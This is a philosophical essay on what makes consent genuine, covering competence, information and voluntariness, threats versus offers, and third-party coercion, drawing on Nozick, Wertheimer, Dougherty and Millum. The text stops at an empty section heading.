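# What makes consent genuine when people can be manipulated or coerced

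## What consent does and the ways it can fail

Consent is the act by which one person allows another to do something that would otherwise wrong her. A surgeon who cuts open an unwilling stranger commits a grave assault, but the same incision does the stranger no wrong if she has asked for the operation and understands it. In ordinary life, consent also separates a loan from a theft and a guest from an intruder. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd gave this moral change its usual nickname in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), and philosophers have argued ever since about what the change consists in and when consent fails to bring it about.

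Courts had reached a similar idea much earlier. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Schloendorff v Society of N.Y. Hosp* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has a right to decide what happens to his own body, and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. The line became a standard reference in medical ethics, but the issue in the case was whether a charitable hospital was liable for its surgeons, and the hospital won. *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (2025) uses newly discovered hospital records to offer another reading of the dispute.

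### Release from a duty

Consent changes what one person owes another. In Renzo's *Defective Normative Powers* (2022), a traveller desperate to catch a flight asks to borrow a friend's car, and she agrees. Her agreement releases him from a duty not to take it. Taking the car may still be wrong if the trip hardly matters and her family badly needs the car that week, but he no longer wrongs her in the way he would have by taking it without her consent.

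An act can also be right without consent. Bolinger (2019) points out in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* that someone may take another person's mug without asking if a life depends on it and the owner loses little. So consent has a narrower role than making an act right. It cancels a duty that the recipient (the person it is meant to permit to act) owed to the consent-giver.

Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, distinguishes eight accounts of what consent does. On two of them, consent only prevents the person who gave it from complaining later about an act that may still be a serious wrong against her. On the release account, by contrast, the act does not wrong her. Renzo treats release as common ground among philosophers, who disagree about what it takes to bring it about.

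### How a yes can be missing, void or badly obtained

The simplest way consent can fail is that the person never agreed to the act. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient may have good reasons, including a well-founded guess at what she would have said, but he does not have her agreement. Agreement can also be missing when the person did consent, but to something else. In an example from *The Scope of Consent*, a woman who lets a visitor into her home has not also agreed to let in a third person or to let the visitor kiss her.

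In other cases a person agrees to exactly the act in question, but her agreement doesn't release anyone from the duty not to do it. O'Neil (2018), in *Consent in Clinical Research*, cites the testimony of Mrs M., a survivor of the experiments at Auschwitz. She agreed to take part after a whipping that broke her skin, and after being told that it was a sample of what would happen if she disobeyed. Josef Mengele wronged her with the injections that followed just as much as if she had never agreed.

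Philosophers call such a yes invalid. Dougherty (2020), in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, defines valid consent as consent that releases someone from a duty not to perform the act, and notes that criminal lawyers commonly use "consent" for the valid kind only. Mrs M. did not consent at all in the lawyers' sense. The philosopher John Kleinig agrees, writing that invalid consent is no more consent than an invalid vote is a vote. Kent Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, replies that an invalid argument is still an argument. The choice of word matters little, but it helps to use "agreement" for the yes itself and "valid" or "genuine" consent for a yes that releases someone from a duty, because in the hard cases people agree without giving valid consent.

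A person can also obtain valid consent in a way that wrongs the person who gives it. Suppose a medical researcher tells her subjects about two side effects of an injected drug but omits a third because she has not kept up with the literature. She has failed in a duty to them. Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum, in work that O'Neil discusses, hold that the subjects' consent is still valid, since a researcher who does not know what she is leaving out is not controlling anyone's decision. O'Neil suspects that this is too lenient, at least where the careless researcher has given a patient false information. If the consent is void, the injection itself violates the subject's rights over her body, whereas if it is valid, she can complain about the poor disclosure but not about the injection. Exploitation raises a similar possibility. Ferguson, in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, considers bargains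 to which both sides validly consent and argues that the main wrong in exploitation must be something other than an unfair division of the gains.

Finally, consent may be unable to authorize some acts. A. John Simmons notes in *Consent* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave. The obstacle is the content of the agreement, so better information or a freer choice would not remove it.

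### Competence, information, voluntariness

Almost everyone who writes on the subject accepts three conditions for valid consent. The person giving consent must be competent to decide, know enough about what she is agreeing to, and agree voluntarily. But writers disagree about what it takes to meet each condition.

Competence is the least contentious condition for consent. O'Neil describes it as the capacity to make a decision that reflects one's own values, which requires being able to judge the facts and act on that judgement. It varies with the decision, so a patient may be able to consent to ordinary treatment but not to a similarly complex experiment, if she cannot grasp how research differs from care. It also varies over time. Someone who cannot decide about treatment during an acute manic phase may be able to do so a month later.

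Bromwich and Millum separate two requirements within the information condition, one about what the recipient of consent must disclose and the other about what the person consenting must understand. The first is often met without the second. Volunteers in clinical trials, for example, often still believe that a doctor chose their treatment for their personal benefit, even after a careful explanation that the choice is random. If valid consent requires them to understand every fact that matters to their decision, researchers have been violating subjects' rights on a large scale for years. O'Neil finds this conclusion alarming enough to count against the requirement. If honest disclosure is enough, however, people can validly consent to things they have badly misunderstood.

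Voluntariness is even harder to judge. Ethicists agree about Mrs M. but disagree about the homeless man who joins a risky trial for the money and the prisoner who volunteers for a shorter sentence. Some consider how much pressure the person was under, while others ask whether anyone wronged the person by applying it. Pressure alone does not seem to make consent invalid. In an example of Dougherty's, a coach threatens to drop a player who refuses a steroid test. The player agrees only because she wants to stay on the team, but her agreement is valid because the coach is entitled to drop her. Manipulation and the gradual shaping of a person's wants are even harder to fit under the voluntariness condition. In the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines a host who offers a guest an ornament because a bullying family punished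 every wish of his own. The host sincerely wants the guest to have it. Pettigrew thinks that taking it is still wrong, but less wrong than taking it without the offer, which suggests that validity may come in degrees.

Theorists can also set the conditions for valid consent too high. Hurtig uses this possibility to argue that consent never changes what others may do. Suppose someone agrees to a large facial tattoo that will be expensive, painful, ugly and permanent, and that he will enjoy only briefly. If he does not realise that the reasons against it are decisive, he lacks relevant knowledge. If he realises this and agrees anyway, he is irrational and so not competent. Either way, his consent is invalid. By the same reasoning, people can validly consent only to what the balance of reasons already favours, so their consent makes no difference. Hurtig adds that it would be arbitrary to excuse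 this irrationality while disqualifying people who are drunk or severely depressed, since their condition matters because it makes them irrational.

The argument is ingenious, but a bad choice doesn't prove that someone is unable to choose. The man with the tattoo may have weighed his reasons poorly even though his capacity to weigh them was intact, whereas drunkenness damages that capacity. The right to decide about one's own face means little if it covers only wise decisions. The conditions for genuine consent must therefore be thresholds that an ordinary person can meet even when choosing foolishly.

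### Authorisation and the signed form

Hospitals and courts need rules they can check, but people can follow a rule without achieving its purpose. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp based the standard account of informed consent on this problem. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 history of the subject, distinguishes two meanings of "informed consent".

In one sense, informed consent is an autonomous authorisation. A patient gives it when she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. Requiring full understanding and total freedom from influence would put consent out of reach. In authorising a treatment, the patient uses her own right to give another person the right to act, and takes on some responsibility for what follows. She does not do this if she merely yields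 to authority, as a child does when submitting to a school principal's punishment. The definition does not mention disclosure, and a physician undergoing a procedure she knows well may need none.

In the other sense, informed consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Consent in either sense can occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp describe Carol, aged nineteen, who gives a kidney to her injured twin after long reflection and detailed talks with the surgeons. She autonomously authorises the surgery, but her consent is not legally effective because the legal age for consenting to surgery in her state is twenty-one. The opposite case, legally valid consent without autonomous authorisation, is more troubling. Under a North Carolina statute that they cite, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, whether or not the patient did.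 Even an uninformed patient could count as having consented, provided that a reasonable person would have agreed if informed.

Faden and Beauchamp propose judging institutions' consent rules by the standard of autonomous authorisation, rather than abandoning the rules. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer signatures that authorise nothing. *Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* disputes such a sharp separation between the two, arguing that a law which treats consent as effective already presupposes that the person decided autonomously, even if that presupposition is baseless.

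### A state of mind or a message

Philosophers disagree about what consent is. On the mental-state view, it is an attitude, such as a decision to waive one's claim against the act, and a signature, word or nod is only evidence of it. On the communicative view, there is no consent until the person expresses it. Hybrid views require both the attitude and its expression.

Hurtig defends the mental-state view with the case of two people who can reach each other only by post. One asks to stay at the other's house. The host reads the letter on Monday and posts a warm reply that evening, which the guest reads on Wednesday. Hurtig argues that the host surely consented on Monday. This counts against the view that the message must arrive, but not against the view that the host need only try to send it. Hurtig's other example is stronger. A fully lucid patient who is paralysed and unable to speak wants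 an operation but has no way to tell the surgeon. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) likewise accept that a promise must reach someone to be a promise but deny that consent must.

The case for communication starts from the recipient's side. Bolinger imagines a world without consent, where a surgeon acts permissibly only if the patient stably and autonomously desires the operation. Arnold asks Beth to operate. If he is insincere, or discovers halfway through that he did not want the operation, Beth has seriously wronged him, so a conscientious Beth will refuse. People need a way to make it safe for others to come close to them, and a hidden attitude cannot provide one. Bolinger concludes that communicative behaviour must ordinarily be enough for consent, even without the inner intention. Renzo tries to accommodate both sides. He holds that full-blooded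 consent requires the consent-giver to have the right state of mind and the recipient to be sensitive to it. If the recipient acts in disregard of that state of mind, the consent is defective and something is still owed, perhaps an apology or an explanation.

On the mental-state view, a sufficiently perceptive observer could know that a person consents even if she has not said so, but she must already have the relevant attitude. On either view, a person has not consented merely because she would form that attitude if asked.

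### Why require consent at all

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reviews seven reasons for requiring it, including trust in doctors and ownership of one's body. Three matter most for judging whether consent is genuine.

The plainest reason to require consent is that it protects people. They usually know their own good better than strangers do, and care about it more, so letting them refuse protects them from harm. But this reason holds only when they do know better. Families sometimes judge better than the patient, and the encyclopedia raises the prospect of algorithms that reliably predict which treatments patients will be glad to have had. Protection also doesn't explain why acting without consent can be wrong even when it does no harm. At the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital, researchers injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the cells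 were, and argued that the risk was too slight to require disclosure. O'Neil replies that the researchers clearly infringed the patients' right to decide what happens to their bodies, whether or not the injections harmed them.

That reply appeals to autonomy, which means governing one's own life by one's own decisions. Autonomy explains why doctors must respect a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a transfusion that would save her. It has trouble explaining the case of a patient who refuses urgent, safe surgery because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. His refusal is too ill-informed to be autonomous, yet standard practice forbids doctors to operate on him by force. The conditions for a binding refusal therefore seem less demanding than those for binding consent.

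Non-domination may be a better reason for requiring consent, though it is more familiar in political philosophy than in medicine. On this view, nobody should live at another person's mercy, even if that person is kind, and a patient who can refuse treatment does not depend on her doctor's goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that close monitoring could restrain doctors just as well, yet people would still think consent necessary.

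Someone who requires consent to protect people will care mainly whether a person's yes matches her interests. Someone who requires it to respect autonomy will look at how she came to say yes, and an opponent of domination will ask whether she could have said no. These concerns lead to two tests. Under the predictability test, a yes counts, or the recipient may act without one, if someone could reliably foresee that the person would agree. Under the robustness test, a yes counts only if she would also give it across a specified range of other circumstances.

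## How threats defeat consent

A mugger who demands a wallet at knifepoint gains no right to the money when his victim agrees to hand it over. The reason is not obvious, since she chooses to do so. *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention* uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between compulsion, which makes an alternative impossible, and coercion, which leaves the alternative open but makes its consequences worse. A thief who tears the wallet from her pocket uses compulsion, whereas the mugger leaves her a choice, which she makes sensibly. *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance* points out that someone in her position may be well informed and acting on an authentic preference for life over money.

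Thomas Hobbes thought agreements made out of fear were binding. "Covenants extorted by fear are valid," he wrote in 1651. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* finds a related thought in Thomas Aquinas, who held that fear of violence does not make an act involuntary. Few philosophers now agree with Hobbes about consent. *Consenting Under Coercion* (2023) treats it as clear that a man who threatens a woman into agreeing to sex seriously wrongs her because she has not validly consented. Philosophers disagree about how the threat invalidates consent.

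### Nozick's conditions

Modern discussion of coercion begins with an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the encyclopedia's slightly simplified version of his analysis, one person coerces another if and only if six conditions hold:

1. The coercer aims to keep the other person from doing a certain act.
2. He communicates a claim to her.
3. His claim indicates that, if she does the act, he will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable to her than not doing it.
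4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She does not do the act.
6. Part of her reason is to make that consequence less likely.

In the mugging, the act that the mugger wants to prevent is keeping the wallet. He tells his victim that he will stab her if she keeps it, and she believes him and hands it over, at least partly to avoid the knife. If she runs away instead, he has only attempted to coerce her. If she had already decided to give him the money out of pity, he has not coerced her either, because the threat played no part in her decision. *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?*, published by E-International Relations, reproduces a fuller wording of Nozick's account, which requires the threat to make the act "substantially less eligible", so a very weak threat does not qualify.

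*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls Nozick's account "coercee-focused" because it explains coercion by how the victim's situation changes. Earlier writers paid more attention to the coercer's power to enforce his will, including by direct force. Nozick's focus suits the study of consent, since consenting is something the victim does. But his six conditions are too broad, because an ordinary sale can meet all of them. Suppose a travel agent who wants a customer's money tells her that she will get no holiday if she keeps it. She believes him and pays, partly to avoid going without the holiday.

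### Threats, offers and the baseline

In both threats and offers, someone proposes to do one thing if the other person agrees and another if she refuses. The encyclopedia notes that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. We distinguish a threat from an offer by comparing the proposal with a baseline situation.

A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse for her than the baseline, and an offer if it is not. The mugger's victim would rather lose her wallet than be stabbed, so the stabbing is the outcome to compare with the baseline. People who keep their wallets do not normally get stabbed, so the mugger would make her worse off than normal for refusing, and his proposal is a threat. The travel agent's customer would like a holiday, so the outcome to compare is going without one. Since people do not normally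 get free holidays, refusing leaves her no worse off than normal, and the proposal is an offer.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". His example of a slave shows that this phrase can be read in two ways. An owner who regularly beats his slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs a certain task. If the baseline is what usually happens, the proposal is an offer, because refusing would leave the slave no worse off than usual. But if the baseline is what the slave is owed, which is not to be beaten at all, the proposal is a threat. If the slave performs the task to escape the beating, it is hard to deny that the owner has coerced him.

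Nozick let the recipient's preference decide between the two baselines when they differ. The slave would prefer the one on which nobody beats him. Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only when the baselines differ, and proposed that they should always set the baseline. The encyclopedia replies that workers would like pay without work and customers would like free electricity. If their wishes set the baseline, an employer who proposes to fire shirkers is coercing them, and so is a utility that proposes to cut off people who do not pay. Gorr's question is still a good one, because the slave's preference seems to count on account of his right to what he prefers, and in that case the right could have settled the matter by itself.

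Harry Frankfurt objected that Nozick's baseline, the ordinary course of events, is unstable. In an example from the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026), a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. David Zimmerman considered proposals that look like offers because of something the proposer has already done. He imagined a destitute man on an island whose only prospect is a job at starvation wages. If the employer also stops people from building boats to leave, Zimmerman would compare the job with the life the man could have had on the mainland and call the offer coercive. The encyclopedia suggests that the coercion lies in preventing the man from leaving rather than in the wage offer.

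For consent, the baseline for telling threats from offers should be what the person is owed. If we used the ordinary course of events instead, someone could turn his threats into offers by carrying them out often enough.

Alan Wertheimer built this idea into a two-part test in his 1987 book on coercion, which remains the usual starting point. A proposal coerces someone only if it threatens to make her worse off than she ought to be, typically by violating her rights, and leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in. The slave owner's proposal meets both conditions. The coach's threat over the steroid test fails the first, because he is entitled to drop the player. A wrongful but trivial threat fails the second, because the victim could reasonably resist it. How much she must withstand depends on what is demanded of her. A threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable choice but to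 sign a contract, yet not excuse her for committing murder. Edmundson (2010) calls the test "thoroughly moralized", because both parts call for moral judgements.

### No acceptable alternative

Wertheimer's test requires both that the threatener acts wrongly and that the victim has no reasonable alternative. The simplest explanation of why coerced consent is void would use only the lack of alternatives. When the mugger's victim says "I had no choice", she means that no sensible person would have taken the only other option.

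A lack of acceptable alternatives does not by itself invalidate consent. A patient who will die without surgery may find refusing unthinkable, but her consent is as valid as anyone's. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* makes this point with the example of a cancer patient who must either accept unpleasant treatment or risk the unchecked growth of the disease. If having no acceptable alternative voided consent, the people with most to gain from an operation would be unable to authorise it, and surgeons would wrong them by saving their lives.

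One could reply that a lack of options matters only when other people cause it. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* distinguishes bad luck from the coercive acts and omissions of others. It acknowledges that the distinction may seem odd, because the person's situation can look the same to her either way. The distinction is roughly right, but accepting it means giving up the original explanation. The validity of consent now depends on what caused the lack of options, so two people with equally bad options can differ in whether their consent is valid.

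In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty (2019) imagines a customer who wants to get into the VIP area of a nightclub that is close to ruin. In one version, he threatens to stop coming unless the owner lets him in, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In the other, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost the club the same amount. The owner lets him in both times. The owner faces the same loss and is equally desperate in both versions, but the consent is valid when the customer threatens to stay away and invalid when he threatens slander.

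A threat can defeat consent even if it is not hard to resist. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* compares offering a man a million pounds for his sofa, when he badly needs to pay a mortgage, with threatening to beat him unless he sells it. He might find it easier to face the beating than to turn down the money, but his consent to the sale is valid if he takes the million and voidable if he gives in to the threat.

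### One will subjected to another

A person who is threatened still seems capable of genuine action. The victim of a mugging weighs her options, and may even talk the mugger into letting her keep her keys. *The Possibility of Choice* (Pallikkathayil, 2011) considers and rejects the view that victims of coercion are incapable of genuine action. So if threats defeat consent through their effect on the victim's will, it doesn't seem to be because she literally stops acting and becomes the mugger's instrument.

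*The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* (Lovett 2024) offers a better version. The mugger's victim can still choose, but the gun puts her in his power and subordinates her will to his. At first, this also seems to explain why the dying patient's consent to surgery can be genuine. Her illness has no will, and the surgeon is not using it to get his own way, so nobody has subordinated her will to theirs.

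But people can have power over one another without voiding consent. Suppose the only person whose kidney would save a patient's life asks $5,000 for it. In *Workplace Coercion*, a Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post on Pallikkathayil's account, Jessica Flanigan uses this example and observes that most of us react differently to the seller than to a mugger. Yet the patient is at the seller's mercy. The coach, too, gets the player to do what he wants by making it worse for the player to refuse. To exclude these cases, a defender of the subjection view has to say that only illegitimate power voids consent, and then explain which power is illegitimate.

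Dougherty raises a different problem for views that focus on the threatener's attempt to control someone. In one example, a man knows that he will lose his temper and smash a woman's glasses if she doesn't let him pinch her, and he warns her purely for her own good. She agrees to the pinch to save her glasses, and her consent is void even though he wasn't trying to control her. Her consent is also void if she gives in because a reliable witness has told her of his reputation. A defender of the subjection view can reply that someone can live in another's power without receiving any orders, and that a man whose reputation makes people obey dominates them whether or not he means to. The example therefore counts more against views based on intentional control than against views based on domination.

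### A permission the threatener cannot gain

The remaining explanation begins with the wrong done to the victim. David Owens holds that consent is invalid when the recipient wrongs the consent-giver in obtaining it. Similarly, Kimberly Ferzan's *Consent and Coercion* describes one role of wrongful coercion as impairing the coercer's normative standing, which shifts the focus away from the state of the victim's will.

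Dougherty explains why the wrong should matter by imagining an argument between the parties. A bully threatens to smash a woman's glasses unless she lets him pinch her. She agrees, and he pinches her. When she complains, he answers that she consented. She can reply that he wrongfully used a threat to get her consent, so he cannot now appeal to it and her original complaint stands.

Not every wrong committed in obtaining consent invalidates it. Suppose a man threatens to stop visiting his wife's nightclub unless she lets him into the VIP area, and humiliates her by saying so in company. She can complain about the humiliation, but her consent is valid. Dougherty's Complaint Principle therefore covers only certain complaints. Under the principle, consent is invalid if the person consents only because someone has attached a penalty to refusal, she has a legitimate complaint against their doing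 so, and her complaint concerns how the penalty changes her incentives to refuse. There is an exception for some threats by outsiders. The penalty need not fall on the person who consents. If a terrorist threatens to bomb a distant city unless a farmer agrees to be pinched, the farmer can complain that the terrorist has made other people's lives depend on his answer.

This explanation depends on a separate account of why threats are wrong. Stephen White's *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015) illustrates the need for one with a case in which Green threatens to beat Brown up if he enters Malibu. Brown stays away and Green never touches him, so the account must explain what she did wrong without appealing to a beating. As Dougherty reports it, White's view is that people are entitled to "deliberative security", which means they should be able to choose on the assumption that whether others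 treat them permissibly does not depend on which option they take. Green's threat takes that assurance away from Brown.

Pallikkathayil offers a closely related explanation. *The Possibility of Choice* takes seriously the idea that a victim cannot consent to taking part in the coercer's plan, but traces that inability to a more basic loss of "normative authority", the ability to change at her own discretion what she and others are permitted or obliged to do. Flanigan explains this loss by arguing that a person can authorise an interaction only if she could also have vetoed it, ending it by saying no. A mugger's victim has no veto, because he will stab her if she refuses. She is entitled to one because he intends to wrong her. An employee whose boss threatens to fire her for persistent lateness is not entitled to one, since the boss may permissibly carry out the threat. If he threatens to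 fire her for refusing sex, Pallikkathayil looks for an independent wrong, such as a breach of a contract that limits the grounds for dismissal. That seems a fragile basis for condemning him. Flanigan would add that an employer who radically changes someone's job has deceived her about what it involved.

This explanation is consistent with the dying patient's valid consent. Her disease wrongs nobody, and the surgeon attaches no penalty to her refusal. If she refused, he would leave her untreated because she told him to. But suppose that the surgeon, who has a duty to treat her, says he will operate only if she also joins his drug trial. Her illness and her need for the operation are unchanged. She still validly consents to the surgery, but her agreement to join the trial is void because he has made something she is owed depend on it. An account based only on her lack of alternatives could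 not explain why one agreement is valid and the other is void. It also matters what she is owed. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* argues that desperate patients with no other hope of care can voluntarily accept conditions on entering a study, even ones they would rather reject.

The wrongfulness of a threat therefore best explains why consent fails in the central cases. But on this account, nobody can tell whether consent is valid without first knowing what people owe one another.

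### Can voluntariness be a plain fact?

Some bioethicists want a definition of voluntariness that doesn't depend on moral judgments. In 2011 Robert Nelson, Tom Beauchamp and colleagues defined a voluntary act as one that a person performs intentionally and substantially free of controlling influences, which they presented as a value-neutral definition. They recommended using a questionnaire to measure how far people feel in control of their decisions about research. Wertheimer replied the following year that no value-neutral idea of voluntariness can explain when and why consent is invalid.

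The neutral view matches common sense in one respect, since whether someone acted voluntarily seems to depend on her and not on the terms of someone else's contract. Suppose the player believes, wrongly but on good evidence, that the coach has no authority to drop her, and so thinks he is coercing her. Dougherty accepts that when she later sees the coach's contract, she must conclude that her consent was valid all along. A defender of the neutral view can say, more naturally, that the coach's threat controlled her decision to some degree whatever the terms of his contract, and that his authority bears only on whether he was entitled to control it. The same description fits law enforcement, which people ordinarily call coercive even when it is justified.

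Wertheimer's side has the stronger argument about validity. If a purely psychological measure of control treats a patient's calm choice of surgery as valid consent, it must treat a calm mugging victim's choice the same way. The neutral theorist can separate these two cases by counting only control by other people, but that doesn't resolve the nightclub cases. The customer who threatens to stay away has exactly as much influence over the owner as the customer who threatens slander, so nothing about the owner's mind distinguishes the two threats.

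A defender of the neutral view might accuse Wertheimer of arguing in a circle, where consent is invalid because the threat is wrong, and the threat is wrong because it produces invalid consent. Dougherty replies that whether the threat is wrong and whether the consent is valid are separate questions. It is wrong to control people by threatening to smash their glasses, whatever we want from them, and we can know this before asking whether they have consented to anything.

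Both sides can keep much of what they want if "voluntary" is used descriptively. A hospital can then use a questionnaire to detect pressure that it ought to investigate. But the score alone cannot establish that consent is void, since a legitimate threat and an illegitimate one could produce the same score.

### When nobody knows what refusal will bring

In all of these examples, the victim knows what will happen if she refuses, but victims often don't. In *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, Dougherty describes several reasons why a person might keep his threats vague. Vagueness lets him deny afterwards that he made any threats, and wait for a refusal before deciding what to do about it. It also makes it hard for the other person to weigh the risks, which may push her into the safe choice of giving in. Sometimes he may not know himself whether he is threatening her.

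Dougherty's solution is the Subjective Principle. Consent is invalid if a person gives it because she believes, or thinks there is some chance, that she would suffer a penalty for refusing, and that penalty would be illegitimate. An unloaded gun coerces someone as effectively as a loaded one if she can't tell the difference. The principle also covers an attacker who threatens to spin the cylinder of a revolver holding a single bullet and fire. But if a man invites his father to stay because he wants to see him, and the father then threatens to destroy his son's childhood belongings if the son backs out, the invitation still stands because the threat didn't cause it.

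The principle doesn't refer to what the recipient has done, and Dougherty argues that it shouldn't. A violent husband may see himself as a decent person who is occasionally provoked, and so not realise that his wife agrees to things out of fear. A boss may offer an employee an undeserved benefit in return for sex without intending a threat. She may still reasonably suspect that someone willing to break the company's rules to get sex will also break them to punish a refusal. If either woman agrees because of this fear, her consent is void, even though the man never meant to frighten her.

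In another example, Leo emails his new flatmate Ally to ask if he can use her bread machine. She agrees as she leaves for a retreat where nobody can reach her, explaining that she was bullied in her last flat for refusing a similar request. Dougherty concludes that Leo lacks her valid consent, even though he has done nothing to make her expect bullying from him.

This conflicts with Owens's view that consent fails because the recipient wronged the person who gave it, since Leo has not wronged Ally. The Complaint Principle as it stands does not cover her either, because Dougherty framed it for people with accurate beliefs, and nobody is actually going to bully her. The explanation therefore needs a slight change: her consent fails because she gives it to avoid a wrong, whether or not anyone is preparing to commit one. This explanation still depends on moral judgement, because the penalty she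 fears must be one that would wrong her.

Dougherty's view is hard on people who act in good faith. Leo has the email and can leave the bread machine alone. A recipient who sees no sign of the other person's fear cannot protect himself in this way, yet on this view he still infringes her rights. Dougherty compares him to a guest who leaves a party in someone else's leather jacket because it looks exactly like his own. The guest is blameless, but he has to return the jacket because it isn't his. The comparison makes the view easier to accept, but returning a jacket undoes most of the harm, and many acts that need consent cannot be undone. Dougherty concedes that every principle here has a drawback, since one that protected the recipient would have to treat a frightened person's yes as valid consent.

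### Sulking and blame

People often get a reluctant yes with pressure much milder than a threat, such as sulking or accusing the other person of being selfish. Patwardhan has asked how sulking and blame bear on consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stipulates that mere disapproval and wheedling are not coercion, but this leaves open whether consent obtained through them is valid.

Scholars and commentators disagree about actual cases. *Exploring Definitions and Prevalence of Verbal Sexual Coercion* describes scholars who distinguish verbal pressure for sex from rape because it involves no force and the person consents. It also describes the opposing view that such consent is not freely given and that acting on it is akin to sexual assault. Ferzan found the same disagreement in the public debate over a celebrity's behaviour on a date. Some commentators called it sexual assault,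 while others thought it did not undermine consent.

Suppose a man turns cold for the rest of the evening whenever his partner declines sex. He is entitled to feel disappointed, and he has no general duty to be good company. She has no complaint if his coldness is nothing more than that, but she plausibly does if he is using it to make refusal unpleasant. The case is clearer if he blames her. The blame is undeserved because she has only exercised a right, and he is imposing it as a penalty for refusing.

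By Wertheimer's standard, the woman can usually be expected to put up with an evening's bad temper, so her consent is valid even though her partner treats her badly. For Dougherty, the penalty invalidates her consent if she agreed because of it and had a legitimate complaint against it. He deliberately does not require that it be hard to bear. This view has some merit, because she should not have to put up with even a small injustice to keep control of her own body. But it would also invalidate many ordinary agreements, such as agreeing to drive a brother to the airport only to stop his unfair grumbling. Dougherty can soften this result, because he has argued elsewhere that consent can make an act less seriously wrong without making it permissible. That fits the sulking case better than calling the consent simply valid or invalid. The man wrongs his partner by acting on consent he got by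 blaming her, but less seriously than if he had threatened to hit her.

If he has hit her before, though, she may take his silence as a sign that he is about to hit her again, and agree for that reason. Her consent is then void on Dougherty's view, even if he would only have gone on sulking.

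## Consent given under pressure from someone else

Most of the threats discussed so far came from the person who would receive the consent. When someone else makes the threat, its effect on consent is less clear. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, compares three cases. In the ordinary case, Badguy threatens to beat Goodguy up unless Goodguy pays him. Goodguy pays, but the money does not become Badguy's. In the Bystander case, Badguy makes the same threat but tells Goodguy to pay a stranger who knows nothing about the threat. In the Bodyguard case, Badguy threatens to beat Goodguy up, and Goodguy hires a bodyguard.

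The bodyguard is clearly entitled to his fee, although Goodguy would never have hired him without the threat. This is puzzling if threats void consent by making it involuntary, because Goodguy's consent should then be void whoever receives it, just as someone too drunk to sell his car cannot sell it to anyone. More broadly, if we measure threats against what people owe one another, then anyone who agrees to something partly because others have treated him unjustly may count as a victim of third-party coercion. Enoch warns that almost no real-world consent would then be valid.

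The Bodyguard case is easier than it looks. Dougherty's Complaint Principle concerns penalties for refusing consent. Badguy does not care whether Goodguy hires anyone, so the beating is not a penalty for refusing to hire, and the principle does not invalidate the contract. In the Bystander case, Badguy does penalise refusal to make the payment, but the stranger who receives it has done nothing wrong. Enoch is less sure what to think about that case.

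### Void whoever receives it

Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, argues that an illegitimate threat voids consent if it is strong enough to control the victim's decision, no matter who makes the threat. Valid consent requires the person with authority over a decision to make it herself. Someone who leaves her only one reasonable option has in effect made the decision for her, whether he or a stranger benefits.

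Like Wertheimer, Millum makes exceptions for weak threats and legitimate ones. A sixteen-year-old told researchers that he had joined their epilepsy study as a healthy volunteer because his mother would be angry if he didn't. Unless he has something worse to fear, the researchers can reasonably expect him to stand up to her. Millum's example of a threat that may be legitimate concerns Mr R, who is blind and has severe depression that medication has not helped. His psychiatrist recommends electroconvulsive therapy, which terrifies him, and his family say they will stop caring for him at home unless he has it. Losing their care would harm him seriously, but his consent may still be valid, because they may have a right to stop if he refuses to try the treatments his doctors recommend.

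Millum supports the general rule with a case about money. A woman gives a man $500 because someone else has threatened to beat her up if she doesn't. The man, who doesn't know about the threat, puts the cash in his mattress. When she is safe, she asks for it back. Millum thinks the man ought to return it because her consent was invalid, so the money never became his. If he has already spent it and can't easily replace it, Millum is less sure that he must repay her, since the coercer has imposed a cost on them both.

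The rule seems too strict in another case. Someone threatens to beat a woman up unless she gets a tattoo. She asks a tattooist to go ahead, and he has no other way to protect her. Millum agrees that the tattooist may tattoo her, but still thinks her consent is void. A recipient who knows about a threat may act on void consent if doing so would be a reasonable joint decision, one that he and the victim would reach if each took the other's point of view as seriously as their own.

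This test gives plausible results. Suppose the coercer demands that a woman have sex with a man, but will assume they have if they spend time alone in a room. The man may go into the room with her but must not have sex with her, because he would then be using the threat to coerce her himself. The test also limits what a victim can ask for. If she must sell her bicycle for $100 to avoid a beating, she would rather have the money as a gift. But a buyer who needs a bicycle to get to work and cannot afford to give away $100 may buy hers.

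Millum applies the same reasoning to a woman in rural Nigeria who joins a genetic study after consulting her husband. She may have wanted to take part and merely sought his approval. If he forced her, the researchers should look for a way out that she would prefer. They could tell him she did not meet the study's entry criteria, or give her the sticking plaster that real participants wear after a blood test. They have to be careful, because their questions could provoke him to punish her.

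The tattoo case remains awkward for Millum because, if the woman's consent is void, the tattooist seems to violate her rights over her body even though she begged him to do it.

### Obtained by coercion or merely motivated by it

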